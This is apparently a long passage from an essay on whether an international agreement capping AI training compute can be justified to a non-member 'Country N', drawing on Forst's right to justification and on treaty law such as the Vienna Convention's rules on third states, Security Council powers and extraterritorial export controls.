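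A government that banned large AI models everywhere because it believed only God may create minds would fail the test of reciprocity. Even if it obeyed the ban itself, it would be imposing its faith on others. If the members of an agreement justified a cap to every country with an AI industry but ignored the rest, they would fail the test of generality.

Forst applies the tests strictly to the basic rules of a political order. In his view, ordinary laws need only come from an established process of public argument among people who already have equal standing. By analogy, a rule that reserves AI chips for members would have to pass both tests, while a fair procedure could settle whether the cap should be 10^24 or 2 x 10^24 FLOP.

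Reasonable rejection is different from a veto, which the United States can use in the Security Council for a bad reason or for none. Under Forst's principle, Country N can defeat a rule only with an objection that itself passes the tests. If its government opposes the cap to protect the president's brother's server business, the members may go ahead. But if it objects that the members have exempted their own hospitals without being able to say why, the rule is unjustified even if a hundred other states have approved it.

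A state's agreement to the restrictions doesn't settle whether they are justified either. Forst endorses the philosopher Bernard Williams's principle that acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. If Country N signed only to get chips, its signature would therefore be little evidence that the restrictions are justified.

Forst thinks that even a conscientious official in Washington should hear Country N's objections from people there instead of working them out at her desk, partly because we can't know what reasons other people have if we never hear them. The nurse may care less about having a national model than about keeping her patients' records out of foreign data centres, and the official might never think of that. Forst would object even if the official guessed right, because people in Country N would still have no part in making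 the decisions they receive. He wants institutions through which people can demand reasons and challenge them. He calls this "fundamental justice", since people need such institutions before they can work out together what else justice requires.

This right covers some people whom the legal accounts of subjection leave out. Forst holds that claims of justice arise wherever some people rule or dominate others, whether through law or through informal or economic power. By domination he means power over people that nobody has properly justified to them, often with no proper way for them to demand a justification. The head of Country N's laboratory could therefore have a claim even though no foreign government has given her an order.

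In the same volume, the political theorist Simon Caney objects that Forst doesn't make clear what counts as power. Caney also asks about people whom the powerful ignore. Suppose no company sells chips to a very poor country because there is no profit in it, and its people ask why nobody will help. Caney thinks justice requires an answer. Forst replies that we owe such people reasons, and help if they are in need, but as a duty of general morality. He keeps the word "justice" for cases of rule and domination.

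### Three reasons for refusing the chips

Neither Forst nor his critics discuss AI, but the two tests apply readily to it. Suppose the members give Country N three reasons for refusing its order: its training run could kill everyone, they can't verify what it does, and they must stay ahead. Whether these reasons pass depends partly on whether the members themselves keep to the 10^24 FLOP limit.

"Your run could kill everyone" is a good reason if they do. The members aren't alone in valuing survival, and they claim nothing that they deny to Country N. Its government may still dispute the facts, but its own case has to pass the same tests. It wants to exceed the limit for the sake of its schools and clinics. Nearly every country could give that reason, so it would have to accept similar runs by almost 200 other states. If the danger is real, people everywhere can reasonably reject that.

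If the members keep training above the limit, they can't use this reason as it stands, because their own runs could kill everyone too. They might reply that every large run adds to the danger and the world can safely bear only a few. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why the members should have all of them. If the world could safely bear ten large runs a year, Country N could ask for a turn, and the members would need a better reason to refuse than having started first.

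The members might say instead that their own runs are safer because inspectors watch them. This amounts to saying "We cannot verify what you do", which concerns Country N's secrecy more than its model. That reason passes the test of reciprocity only if Country N can also find out what the members do. The American and Chinese inspectors in the report draft would have a motive to catch each other's governments cheating, but Country N would have to trust them both. The reason also no longer applies if Country N opens its own data centre to inspection.

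The demand for verification can still be justified even if members train above the limit, because a ban on uninspected large runs could apply equally to everyone. But that demand would no longer support a ban on Country N's run, because if members may train a model with 5 x 10^24 FLOP under inspection, Country N may do the same.

"We must stay ahead" fails as a justification because Country N could say the same, and they can't both be ahead. The members' interest in leading gives nobody else a reason to give way. If the members have stopped at the limit, it is also unclear what race they are trying to win. If they haven't stopped, this may be the real reason they refuse to sell, but they couldn't justify the refusal that way to the people who have to stay behind.

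The members could improve their argument by saying that careful developers must stay ahead of reckless ones. That appeals to everyone's safety and might be an acceptable justification. But the members would have to accept the same rule for themselves and let another country lead if it proved more careful. The argument would also hardly apply to Country N, whose modest model would threaten nobody's lead.

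The narrower military aim of American export controls is easier to justify to the states they restrict than a wish to stay ahead, because any state may decline to arm a rival, and the United States would have to accept that China could do the same. But the military aim is a poor reason to refuse chips to a health ministry unless there is evidence that they will end up with an army.

### Reasons from a benevolent monarch

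A benevolent monarch could give his subjects excellent reasons for his decisions. Stilz points out that he might consider their interests, allow them advocates and let them plead their case, yet they would still have no power over what he decides. Likewise, an AI council could explain every refusal to Country N courteously and in detail without ever changing its mind.

Forst agrees that such an arrangement would be unjust. He imagines an all-powerful ruler, a great Leviathan, who hands out manna to everyone. People might be much better off than before, but he thinks this would have little to do with justice. For him, the right to justification includes a right to be an equal co-author of the rules you are subject to. This answers the objection, but it also means his principle is hardly an alternative to a vote. If the members of an AI agreement rule over Country N, Forst would require them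 to share power with its people as well as explain themselves.

Eva Erman, another contributor to the 2014 volume, separates the two claims more sharply. In the case of the Barsebäck nuclear plant, Erman thinks Danes should not have equal influence over Swedish decisions, because they don't live under Swedish law over time and their basic interests aren't bound up with those of Swedes across the whole of life. But the plant affects them seriously, so they should have an established way to demand acceptable reasons from Sweden. Forst objects that Erman's approach favours communities that already govern themselves and leaves out people those communities dominate from outside. He would start by asking who dominates whom.

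Country N's position falls between Denmark's and a Swedish town's. Denmark was affected by one Swedish nuclear plant, Barsebäck, while the members of an AI agreement might control for decades which computers Country N can own. But Country N would keep its own courts, taxes and schools. Erman would therefore probably say its people are owed reasons but not an equal vote, while Forst would probably say they are owed a share in making the rules.

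A right to contest decisions falls between hearing a monarch's explanations and having a vote. In her example of Peruvian factories that pollute Bolivia, Stilz suggests that an international commission might protect the Bolivians better than a joint election. They would have no direct influence over the commission's decisions but could contest them or appeal. A monarch whose subjects can get his decisions overturned has lost some of his power. So Stilz's objection is decisive against a right merely to hear reasons, but much weaker against a right to challenge decisions and sometimes win.

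### Who decides what is reasonable?

Someone has to judge whether an objection is reasonable. If the members judge, they will probably find their own reasons convincing. If Country N judges, it has a veto after all. An outsider might be fairer, but Country N could ask what gives the outsider this authority, and someone would then have to judge whether the answer was reasonable. Forst leaves the judgement to the people taking part, not to philosophers acting as experts. He admits that the reason they have to rely on is finite and fallible.

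The problem remains, but it is worse in some cases than in others. Anyone can see, without a theory of what is reasonable, that the members are training above a limit they impose on Country N. Seeing this is certainly easier than measuring everyone's stakes for a weighted vote. Cases are harder to judge when the members have a plausible reason for treating themselves differently, such as better protection against model theft.

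Disagreement about the facts of AI risk is a more serious problem. Caney distinguishes showing that a view is correct, which takes only a sound argument, from justifying the use of power to the people it governs. MIRI's researchers may have a sound argument that superintelligence would kill everyone, but the members may still not have justified the cap to Country N's people if scientists there have studied the evidence and reasonably reached a much lower estimate of the risk. Country N can't justify its training run to people who reasonably think it dangerous either. Each side can then reasonably reject what the other wants, and the side that controls the chips will get its way.

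The members could narrow the disagreement by sharing their evidence, but some of it might help a reckless developer, and Country N can't assess evidence it isn't allowed to see. Reasons alone won't settle the dispute while the risk from AI is uncertain. People who disagree can still agree on a procedure for making the decision, and a vote is the most familiar one. Uncertainty about AI risk therefore strengthens the case for giving outsiders a say.

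### Reasons for people, not only for states

Forst's right belongs to persons rather than to states like Country N. Forst (2001), in *Towards a critical theory of transnational justice*, derives from this individual right a demand for justifiable relations both within states and between them. It is therefore not enough for the members to satisfy Country N's foreign minister, who may care more about a trade deal than about clinics. Country N's government also owes the nurse reasons for running whatever risk the model carries, just as the members owe her reasons for stopping it. A dictator who demands explanations from the members but gives none at home fails the test of reciprocity, but his subjects keep their right against both him and the members.

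In such a large group, reasons have an advantage over votes because a good explanation is worth as much to the nurse however many others hear it, while her single vote among eight billion would count for almost nothing. The members could publish one explanation for all 40 million people in Country N. But they couldn't hear 40 million replies, so most of those people would still need someone else to speak for them.

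### When reasons are enough

Giving reasons can be enough, without a vote, if the members obey the same rule, Country N can check the facts, and the decision doesn't leave it under their continuing power. For example, the members might hold back one shipment in an emergency, after stopping their own large training runs and showing Country N why. Country N's people could contest the explanation but would gain little from a vote on the shipment. On Valentini's approach, the need to save lives might also favour a small body that can act quickly.

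If the members will keep deciding for years which chips Country N's people may own, those people need a say. They also need one if well-informed people reasonably disagree about the danger, because someone then has to choose between defensible positions. If the members choose alone, their view prevails only because they control the chip supply.

A vote wouldn't end the duty to give reasons. Suppose Country N joins under the book draft, and the conference then votes 100 to 1 to let pharmaceutical companies in a few large states train above the cap. Some democrats would say that Country N's people are still autonomous because they took part. Valentini regards this idea as mostly metaphorical. She can't see how an outvoted minority keeps its autonomy under a rule it thinks mistaken, although taking part may show that the others regard it as an equal. On Forst's principle, Country N could still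 ask why drug companies may train models above the cap when its own clinics may not, and the majority would have to give a reason other than the result of the vote.

Caney thinks a distribution can be unjust even if people reached it by giving each other proper reasons. So the members might give good answers to all of Country N's questions and still owe its clinics a fair share of the medicines that the larger models helped to develop.

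## What treaty law says about states that did not consent

Treaty lawyers ask whether a state agreed to a rule, whereas democratic theorists ask who should have a say in it. If Country N never joined an AI agreement, the members can't impose a legal duty on it just by agreeing among themselves, however good their reasons. Lawyers call this rule *pacta tertiis*, after a Latin maxim that agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties.

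The modern version is Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which says that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. The rule still binds the United States as customary international law, which consists of practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them to.

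In *International Treaties and Third States* (1985), Schweisfurth derives the rule from the equality of states. If some states could bind others by signing a treaty, the others would no longer be independent. Some lawyers wanted to loosen the requirement of consent, but the convention's drafters kept it strict. Rozakis explains in *Treaties and Third States* (1975) that governments would accept only minor and closely controlled changes to their sovereignty.

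### Accepting a duty or a right from outside

Under Article 35, an outsider can take on a duty from a treaty without joining it. The members must intend the provision to create that duty, and the outsider must accept it expressly and in writing. Suppose Country N doesn't want to join the AI agreement but is willing to keep its training runs below 10^24 FLOP. It could send the members a letter accepting only that limit, without taking on a duty to observe their ban on research. Schweisfurth regards such an acceptance as a separate agreement alongside the treaty.

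Taiwan's expected declaration that it will follow the agreement's principles would look similar. But the convention covers only treaties between states, and most governments don't recognise Taiwan as one.

Under Article 36, an outsider can receive a right more easily than an obligation. The members must intend to give the right to the outsider, to a group of states that includes it, or to all states. The outsider is then presumed to agree unless it indicates otherwise. If it uses the right, it must observe the conditions attached. The members could therefore give every state a right to buy chips for training runs below the cap, on condition that the buyer admits inspectors, and N could use this right without joining.

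Under Article 37, the members and an outsider can change the outsider's duty only by agreement, unless they have arranged otherwise. The outsider's rights are less secure, because the article protects a right only if someone can establish that the members meant it to be irrevocable. Schweisfurth, however, writes that the members can't revoke a right without the outsider's consent. If N plans to build its clinics' computer systems around a right to buy chips, it should ask the members to call that right irrevocable in the text.

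A state's consent is often legally valid even when it is given under pressure. Article 52 makes a treaty void if a state signed it because of a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter, so N's acceptance of the cap would be void if N accepted because the members unlawfully threatened to bomb its data centre. At the United Nations conference that adopted the convention, a group of developing countries wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure too. The conference condemned such pressure in a separate declaration but left it out of the article. If N accepts the cap because nobody will sell it chips, its acceptance is therefore legally valid, although on Forst's view it would do little to justify the cap.

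### Two disputes about territory and customs posts

After losing a war to the United States in 1898, Spain ceded the Philippines to it. The lines that the peace treaty drew around the archipelago included a small island called Palmas, which the Netherlands said it had ruled since the seventeenth century. In the *Island of Palmas Case* (1928), the arbitrator, Max Huber, decided for the Netherlands. He reasoned that Spain could not transfer more rights than it had, and that its treaty with the United States could not be interpreted as disposing of the rights of other independent countries.

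The American government had sent the Netherlands a copy of the treaty in 1899, and the Dutch had made no reservations about the lines. Huber thought that a state might weaken its claim to land it had never governed by staying silent, but could not lose land it did govern that way. By the same reasoning, if the members sent N a copy of their AI agreement and N never replied, N would not lose its authority over data centres on its own soil.

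The second dispute concerned customs posts around Geneva. After the Napoleonic Wars, the European powers had France keep its customs line back from part of the Swiss border, which created a duty-free zone on French territory. They arranged a similar zone in neighbouring Savoy, which later became French. In the Treaty of Versailles, the victors of the First World War declared that these arrangements no longer suited present conditions. France argued that this had either abolished the zones or obliged Switzerland to agree to their abolition. Switzerland was not a party to the treaty. It had accepted the relevant article in a note of May 1919, but stated there that it did not agree to give up the zones.

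In *Zones franches de Haute-Savoie et du Pays de Gex* (1932), the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Switzerland, reading the article as leaving the future of the zones to the two countries. The Court added that even if the article had abolished the zones, it would have bound Switzerland only to the extent that Switzerland had accepted it. France had sent a note stating a different understanding, but the note could not change the terms of the Swiss acceptance. If N's letter accepted a cap on training and refused inspections, the members could not interpret it as accepting both.

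The Court also thought one should not lightly presume that states meant to give an outsider a right merely because they agreed on something that benefits it. The Court didn't strictly need either statement to decide the case, because it had already read the Versailles article in Switzerland's favour and had found that Switzerland was itself a party to the original arrangements. But the Vienna Convention follows the Court on both points.

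### Worse off without a new duty

Schweisfurth points out that the Latin maxim is misleading, because treaties often harm outsiders. The North Atlantic Treaty made the Soviet Union less secure. In 1951 the Soviet government tried to discourage Turkey from joining, but could only protest, because the treaty had left its legal rights and duties unchanged. Schweisfurth therefore distinguishes a treaty's effect on an outsider's *interests* from its effect on the outsider's *legal position*, which is all the rule protects.

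Trade agreements can affect non-member states without binding them. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1983, members had to limit their imports from non-members whenever export quotas were in force. Coffee growers in a non-member state could lose their customers, but their government had no duty to export less.

Chip controls restrict sales instead of purchases, but the legal position is the same. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its members could export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states found to comply with an international agency's safeguards. The duty would fall on the exporting states, so the rule on third states would not stop N from losing all 650 of its chips.

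A refusal to sell may still violate another agreement with N. Most countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules restrict export bans. If N and a member of the AI agreement are both in the WTO, then under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention the treaty they share governs their relations with each other, so the AI agreement could not cancel N's trade rights. Schweisfurth notes the odd result that a later treaty can be valid even though concluding it wrongs a state that relied on an earlier one. The members would probably answer that WTO rules contain an exception for essential security interests. Governments disagree about how far that exception reaches and whether a WTO panel may review their use of it.

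### No right to join the negotiations

Some lawyers have argued that a state with enough at stake in a treaty has a right to take part in it. The Soviet scholar Lukashuk, whom Schweisfurth discusses, claimed that the "most directly interested" states had this right and thought a treaty made without them was void.

Schweisfurth objects to Lukashuk's theory, as critics of the all-affected principle do, that almost anyone could qualify. His example is a 1984 treaty in which East Germany and North Korea agreed to work for the withdrawal of foreign forces from South Korea and to speed up Korea's unification. West Germany had a direct interest in anything concerning the unification of divided countries, so under Lukashuk's theory it could have demanded a place in the treaty. The great powers could claim an interest in nearly everything. Schweisfurth also compares states' legal capacity to make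 treaties to adults' legal capacity to marry, which does not entitle anyone to marry a particular person.

He accepts one exception, which is that states can't create a legal regime for a territory without the state that governs it. Nobody could have set up a regime for the Panama Canal without Panama, for example. The exception would help N if the members tried to set up an inspection system for data centres on its territory, but not if they banned exports to it, because they would then be controlling their own goods.

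### How other agreements put pressure on outsiders

Several treaties rely on the distinction between harming outsiders and binding them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under Article 4, members had to stop importing the main controlled substances from non-members in 1990, and a later amendment required them to stop exporting those substances to non-members from 1993. A non-member could legally keep using the substances in refrigerators, but it would have had trouble finding a supplier if it made none itself.

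Every member of the United Nations has since joined. The trade bans gave them a strong reason to, but not the only one. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, and China and India joined within two years. The protocol also lets members trade with an outsider as though it had joined, if they determine that it fully complies with the controls and has reported its data. The MIRI drafts have no such clause for a non-member that stays below the cap and admits inspectors.

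The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and their ordinary uses. Members may not transfer Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, to non-members. Since 2000 they have also been barred from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, including thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities, may go to non-members if the buyer's government certifies that they are for peaceful purposes. An AI agreement could adopt a similar scale, with strict rules for large clusters of AI chips and a simple certificate for laptop processors.

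American chemical companies urged the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, partly because they feared losing exports if the United States stayed out. The convention now has 193 parties, but Egypt, Israel and North Korea are not among them. Trade bans seem to work better on governments that want to trade than on those that believe their security depends on staying out. N wants its model for schools and clinics, so it would probably give in, but a government that wanted superintelligence for its army might not.

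The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement goes further. Regional organisations set catch limits for fish that migrate across the high seas, and under Article 8 only states that belong to the relevant organisation, or agree to apply its rules, may fish these stocks. Any state with a real interest in the fishery may join the organisation, and the members may not refuse it or discriminate against it.

This agreement is legally weaker than a ban on selling chips, because nobody owns fish on the high seas. A state that has not accepted Article 8 can say that other states had no right to take away its freedom to fish there. Only about 90 parties have joined, far fewer than the Montreal Protocol has, and a shipowner can register a vessel in a country that hasn't joined. Trade pressure again helps to bring in states that have stayed outside. In 1996 the members of the international commission for Atlantic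 tuna agreed to stop importing bluefin tuna from Panama, and Panama joined the commission in 1998.

### Custom and the state that keeps objecting

Article 38 leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule binds outsiders as customary law. A rule can become customary law if states generally follow it because they regard it as law. The outsider's duty then comes from the custom, not the treaty.

It is difficult to establish that a treaty rule has become custom and so binds states outside the treaty. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that Germany had to accept a convention's method for drawing maritime boundaries, although Germany had signed the convention but not ratified it. The International Court of Justice disagreed, because too few states had followed the method out of a sense of legal duty. The Court did accept in principle that a treaty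 rule could become custom through widespread practice, provided that the states whose interests the rule specially affected were among those following it.

A cap on AI training would face the same difficulty. Most countries have never trained a model above 10^24 FLOP, but they may have lacked the money, the chips or the interest. Their restraint would support a customary rule only if they believed the law required it. N could also argue that a cap specially affects countries about to build their first large model. On this view, counting only the practice of the United States and China would leave out the states with the most to lose.

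Lawyers have disagreed about whether a custom binds a state that never accepted it. Schweisfurth, following Rozakis, prefers the view that each state must recognise the custom itself, since otherwise a group of states could get round Article 34 by calling their treaty rule a custom. Most lawyers today think general acceptance is enough, but they make an exception for a "persistent objector". In a 1951 case about Norwegian fisheries, the International Court of Justice said that a supposed ten-mile limit for bays would not apply to Norway because it had always opposed attempts to apply the limit to its coast.

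To use this exception, N would have to object clearly while the rule was still forming and keep objecting. One speech at the General Assembly would not be enough. If N stayed silent, it could be bound by the rule, even though silence didn't hurt the Dutch in the Palmas case. The exception does not apply to peremptory norms, such as the ban on genocide, which no state may set aside. A ban on superintelligence could become such a norm only if the international community of states as a whole accepted it as one.

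### Treaties that are supposed to bind everyone

Some lawyers think that certain treaties, such as those that demilitarise a territory or open a canal to all ships, create an "objective regime" that every state must respect. Schweisfurth quotes the French lawyer Philippe Cahier, who found only two cases in practice, the Åland Islands and Namibia, and thought neither proved much. Most members of the UN commission that drafted the Vienna Convention rejected the idea. In any case, states that demilitarise a territory usually have some authority over it, whereas the members of an AI agreement would have none over N's data centres.

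A few Soviet lawyers made the broader claim that the Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the NPT of 1968 bind all states, because the treaties are so important to peace and because outsiders could otherwise defeat their purpose. Scher and colleagues reason similarly when they argue that a halt to AI development must extend to all countries to be effective. Schweisfurth agrees that these are good reasons for wanting every state to join, but denies that they can create a duty for a state that hasn't. I think he is right, because if importance were enough, the states that cared most about a danger could legislate for everyone else by declaring it grave.

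The UN Charter is another supposed exception. Article 2(6) requires the United Nations to ensure that non-members follow its principles as far as necessary for peace and security. Schweisfurth reads this as a duty on the organisation, not on non-members. The article matters little now because nearly every state belongs to the United Nations, and it gives no authority to a separate group of states that forms an AI agreement.

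### A binding decision of the Security Council

The strongest legal way to bind N is through the Security Council. Under Article 25 of the Charter, every UN member agrees to carry out the Council's decisions. If the Council found that large training runs threatened international peace, it could order all states to prevent them, and N would have to obey. Lawyers reconcile this with the rule about consent by saying that N consented in advance when it joined the United Nations. This is correct in law, but N's government probably didn't foresee restrictions on AI when it joined.

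Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004, is the closest model. It bars all states from helping non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass laws against such activities and control the materials involved. The resolution applies to India, which never joined the NPT. During the debate, India said that it would not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed, and other governments questioned whether fifteen states should legislate for the world.

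The resolution avoided the hardest dispute by not asking India to give up its own weapons. An AI resolution that followed it closely could require N to stop private companies and criminals from training models above the cap. N's planned run is a government project, so stopping it would take something closer to the Council's orders to Iran and North Korea to halt their nuclear programmes. North Korea tested nuclear weapons again after it was ordered to stop, so a legal duty doesn't guarantee compliance.

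A resolution of this kind needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Under the report draft, the United States and China would already agree, but any of the other three could still block it. A permanent member could also veto any later measure against its own laboratories. The Council could therefore impose the cap on N more easily than on the states best able to build superintelligence.

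As a state outside the Council, N could still join the discussion without a vote under Article 31 of the Charter, but only if the Council considered that the matter specially affected N's interests. The law therefore already contains a weak form of the all-affected principle, although the Council decides which states are affected.

### The book draft, clause by clause

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that its drafters are not well-versed in international law and expect experts to revise the text. Most of its proposals for outside states fit the rule, and some of the others need only different wording. The table assumes that Country N has never joined the treaty and that the Security Council has ordered nothing.

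| Provision | Does it fit the rule? |
|---|---|
| Members presume against selling N AI chips or the machines that make them (Article VI) | Yes; the duty falls on the sellers |
| Members need authorisation to sell N other advanced chips (Article VI) | Yes, for the same reason |
| Members may not teach, fund or publish banned research (Article VIII) | Yes, even if N's scientists lose their foreign colleagues |
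| The council may ask N for information (Article X) | Yes; N may decline |
| The nation where a suspected site is located must admit inspectors within 24 hours (Article X) | Not if "nation" includes non-members |
| Only members may own or operate certain AI chips (Article I) | Not if it forbids N to own them |
| Members may act against a non-member's activities "in violation of" the articles (Article XII) | No; N can't violate a duty it doesn't have |

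The wording on inspections may be an accident. Elsewhere, Article X requires the inspected "Party" to approve the inspectors and limits how often inspections may occur in a "Party's" territory, so the clause was probably meant to cover only members. Replacing "nation" with "Party" would fix the problem. As it stands, the clause would also let foreign officials waiting for permission to enter a site in N search people and vehicles leaving it.

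The clause on owning chips may be a promise among members to keep chips away from outsiders, which members are free to make. But its wording, that only parties "may" own or operate such chips, sounds like a prohibition on everyone else. On that reading, it has no legal effect on N. If N's health ministry already owns 650 chips when the agreement takes effect, it still owns them afterwards, and a member that seized them would need some other legal ground.

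The phrase "in violation of" has more serious consequences. When one state breaks a duty it owes to another, the injured state may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a trade agreement. Countermeasures may not include force. N owes no duty under the AI agreement, so the members could not take even countermeasures against it for exceeding the cap. They could still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as refusing visas. To bomb the data centre, they would need the Security Council's authority or a valid claim of self-defence.

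When India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, many governments condemned the tests and some imposed sanctions. They could do so without claiming that India had violated the NPT, which it had never joined.

The draft gives outsiders rights only if its drafters intended it to. N might argue that Article 36 of the Vienna Convention gives it a right to insist on the limits in Article XII, such as the instruction to minimise harm to civilians. This is doubtful under the test from the free zones case, because only members can complain about the misuse of protective actions, which suggests that the drafters didn't mean to give outsiders a right. Adding a sentence that says members owe these limits to every state would probably create one.

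A state that joins and later leaves would be in a worse legal position than N. Under Article XV, it must give a year's notice and, before leaving, hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. These duties bind it because it accepted them when it joined. The article also provides that a former member remains subject to protective actions. It is doubtful that a state can agree in advance to let others attack it, because the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm and Article 53 of the Vienna Convention makes void any treaty that conflicts with such a norm. But N could object that it never signed, while a former member would have to win the argument about peremptory norms.

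### Refusal for states, a say for people

The rule on third states, *pacta tertiis*, resembles the all-subjected principle in that both concern legal duties, and neither gives the head of N's laboratory any remedy when suppliers refuse to sell to her. But *pacta tertiis* gives a state the right to refuse a rule, rather than giving its people a say in it as the all-subjected principle does.

The right to refuse a treaty protects a state from new duties better than a vote would. If 190 states approve a cap and N rejects it, the treaty still doesn't bind N. A vote would give N's people a part in the decision, but they would probably lose. However, N's right to refuse gives it no influence over what the members do with their own chips.

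A state that joins a treaty can lose some of its right to refuse later changes to it. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the text from which governments negotiated the Vienna Convention, applies the rule on third states to amendments too. An amendment normally doesn't bind a member that rejects it, but a treaty can provide otherwise. Under a 1949 convention on road traffic, for example, an amendment that a conference adopts by a two-thirds majority binds every member that doesn't declare its refusal. The report draft doesn't let members opt out in this way, so by joining, N would agree in advance to any amendments the American and Chinese governments later made, each of which it could refuse if it stayed outside.

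The right to refuse belongs to the state, and treaty law sets few conditions on who may exercise it. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister represents the state without having to show special authority. If a minister signs without the approval that domestic law requires, Article 46 allows the state to use this to invalidate its consent only if the breach was obvious and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

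If N is a dictatorship and its foreign minister accepts the cap in writing, that satisfies the *pacta tertiis* rule, even though nobody consulted the nurse. If the members instead hold a world referendum in which the nurse and everyone else in N can vote, and voters approve the cap over N's objection, that might satisfy the all-subjected principle, but the cap still would not bind N under treaty law.

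## Whether one state's law may govern conduct in another

Most chip controls don't come from a treaty, so the rule that a treaty can't bind a third state without its consent doesn't limit them. American export controls rest on an Act of Congress. If the US Bureau of Industry and Security added Country N to its list of restricted destinations, a distributor in Singapore would need an American licence to ship N a server from a Malaysian factory. N couldn't object that it never consented to the Act, because a statute doesn't depend on foreign consent. It would have to argue that the United States had no right to regulate a sale between two other countries.

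### Making law and enforcing it

Lawyers call this right jurisdiction. Voetelink (2023), in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, divides it into the powers to make law, to apply it in court and to compel people to obey it. A state may have one of these powers without the others. Congress can make the Singapore sale an offence, and an American court can try the distributor if she visits California. But American agents can't search her warehouse unless Singapore lets them.

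The best-known judgment on the subject concerned the *Lotus*, a French steamer that hit a Turkish coal ship in the Mediterranean in 1926, killing eight people. Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch, and France objected that Turkey couldn't try a Frenchman for what he did aboard a French ship. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice decided for Turkey by its president's casting vote.

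The Court said that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without a rule that permits it. But it gave states "a wide measure of discretion" to extend their laws and the jurisdiction of their courts to conduct abroad, unless a particular rule forbids it. Criddle (2024), in *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, regards this as a sweeping invitation to legal imperialism. France had challenged only Turkey's right to try the officer, so the Court didn't need to address lawmaking in general.

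Many lawyers now put the burden of proof on the state that makes a law for people abroad, which has to show a "genuine connection" with whatever it regulates. The limit on enforcing laws abroad remains, and it may matter for chips that an agency can switch off remotely. If an American official disabled a chip in N's health ministry, N could say that the United States had exercised power on its territory, just as if an agent had entered the ministry and unplugged the chip. The official might answer that the ministry agreed to this when it bought the chip. That answer would be weaker if a private company owned the chip, because a company can't authorise the United States to enforce American law in N.

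### Six grounds for regulating a foreign sale

Lawyers usually recognise six kinds of genuine connection. The table applies them to the distributor's sale, assuming that she is a citizen of Singapore and that the server never enters the United States.

| Ground | What a state may regulate | Does it cover the sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | People, goods and conduct inside its borders | No |
| Nationality | Its own citizens and companies, wherever they are | No |
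| Effects | Foreign conduct with substantial effects inside its borders | Probably not |
| Passive personality | Some foreign conduct that harms its citizens, such as terrorism | No |
| Protective principle | Foreign conduct that threatens its security or another vital interest | Disputed |
| Universal jurisdiction | Certain grave crimes, such as piracy and genocide, wherever they happen | No |

American officials speak of "US-origin" technology, as if it stayed American wherever it went. Voetelink replies that an object can't have a nationality. An item's connection to the US can also be remote. According to *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the foreign direct product rule for companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, can cover an item because of the plant that produced it. A server with no American parts may therefore be covered. Voetelink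 calls this link "the thinnest nexus with the US imaginable".

The effects ground comes mainly from American competition law. In 1945 a federal appeals court held that the United States could penalise companies for agreements made abroad if the agreements were meant to affect American markets and did so. One server for N's clinics would hardly have a substantial effect in America. A superintelligence that killed everyone would, but so it would in every other country. On this ground every state could regulate large training runs everywhere, so N could make law for laboratories in California. This resembles the all-affected principle, except that each affected state would get the power to rule the others instead of a share in a common decision.

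That leaves the protective principle, which traditionally covers acts such as espionage and counterfeiting a state's currency. Voetelink thinks it can justify the foreign direct product rule. The American government argues that China would use advanced chips to develop weapons and plan military operations. Voetelink admits it is "a big step" from spying to the development of AI, and wants the United States to explain the threat more fully.

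When Voetelink wrote, the rule for advanced computing chips covered shipments to China. It now covers every destination, and the military argument is much weaker for a health ministry in N. Supporters of an AI agreement would appeal to survival instead. No interest is more vital, but they would still have to connect this sale to it, which is hard for a model as modest as N's.

The American government has also used some of its controls to bargain. In November 2025, as part of a trade deal with China, it suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. If a government gives up a security measure in return for trade concessions, rather than because it has revised its view of the danger, other states can reasonably doubt that the measure protected a vital interest.

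In *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, Dodge (2023) finds that the rule fits none of the six grounds, including the protective principle. He doesn't think this settles the matter, because states can come to accept new grounds. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop companies in Europe from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Its European allies protested that this broke international law, and the administration withdrew the controls that November. Dodge contrasts their reaction with that of Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which, unlike China, did not protest against the rules on advanced chips.

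If enough states accept the origin of technology as a ground for regulation, it may become one. But the governments in Dodge's example are partners in the controls and can still buy advanced chips, so their silence is poor evidence of what the states that lose access regard as lawful.

### Economic pressure

Refusing to sell to N's laboratory puts no legal duty on the laboratory, so N's government might argue instead that the United States was interfering in N's affairs. International law forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other may decide for itself, such as whether to join a treaty.

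The International Court of Justice considered economic pressure of this kind in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed and trained rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. It had also stopped economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 percent and, in 1985, imposed a trade embargo. The Court held that support for the rebels breached the customary rule against intervention, but that the economic measures did not. In its view, a state doesn't have to keep trading with another unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it to. The Court did find that the embargo violated a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries.

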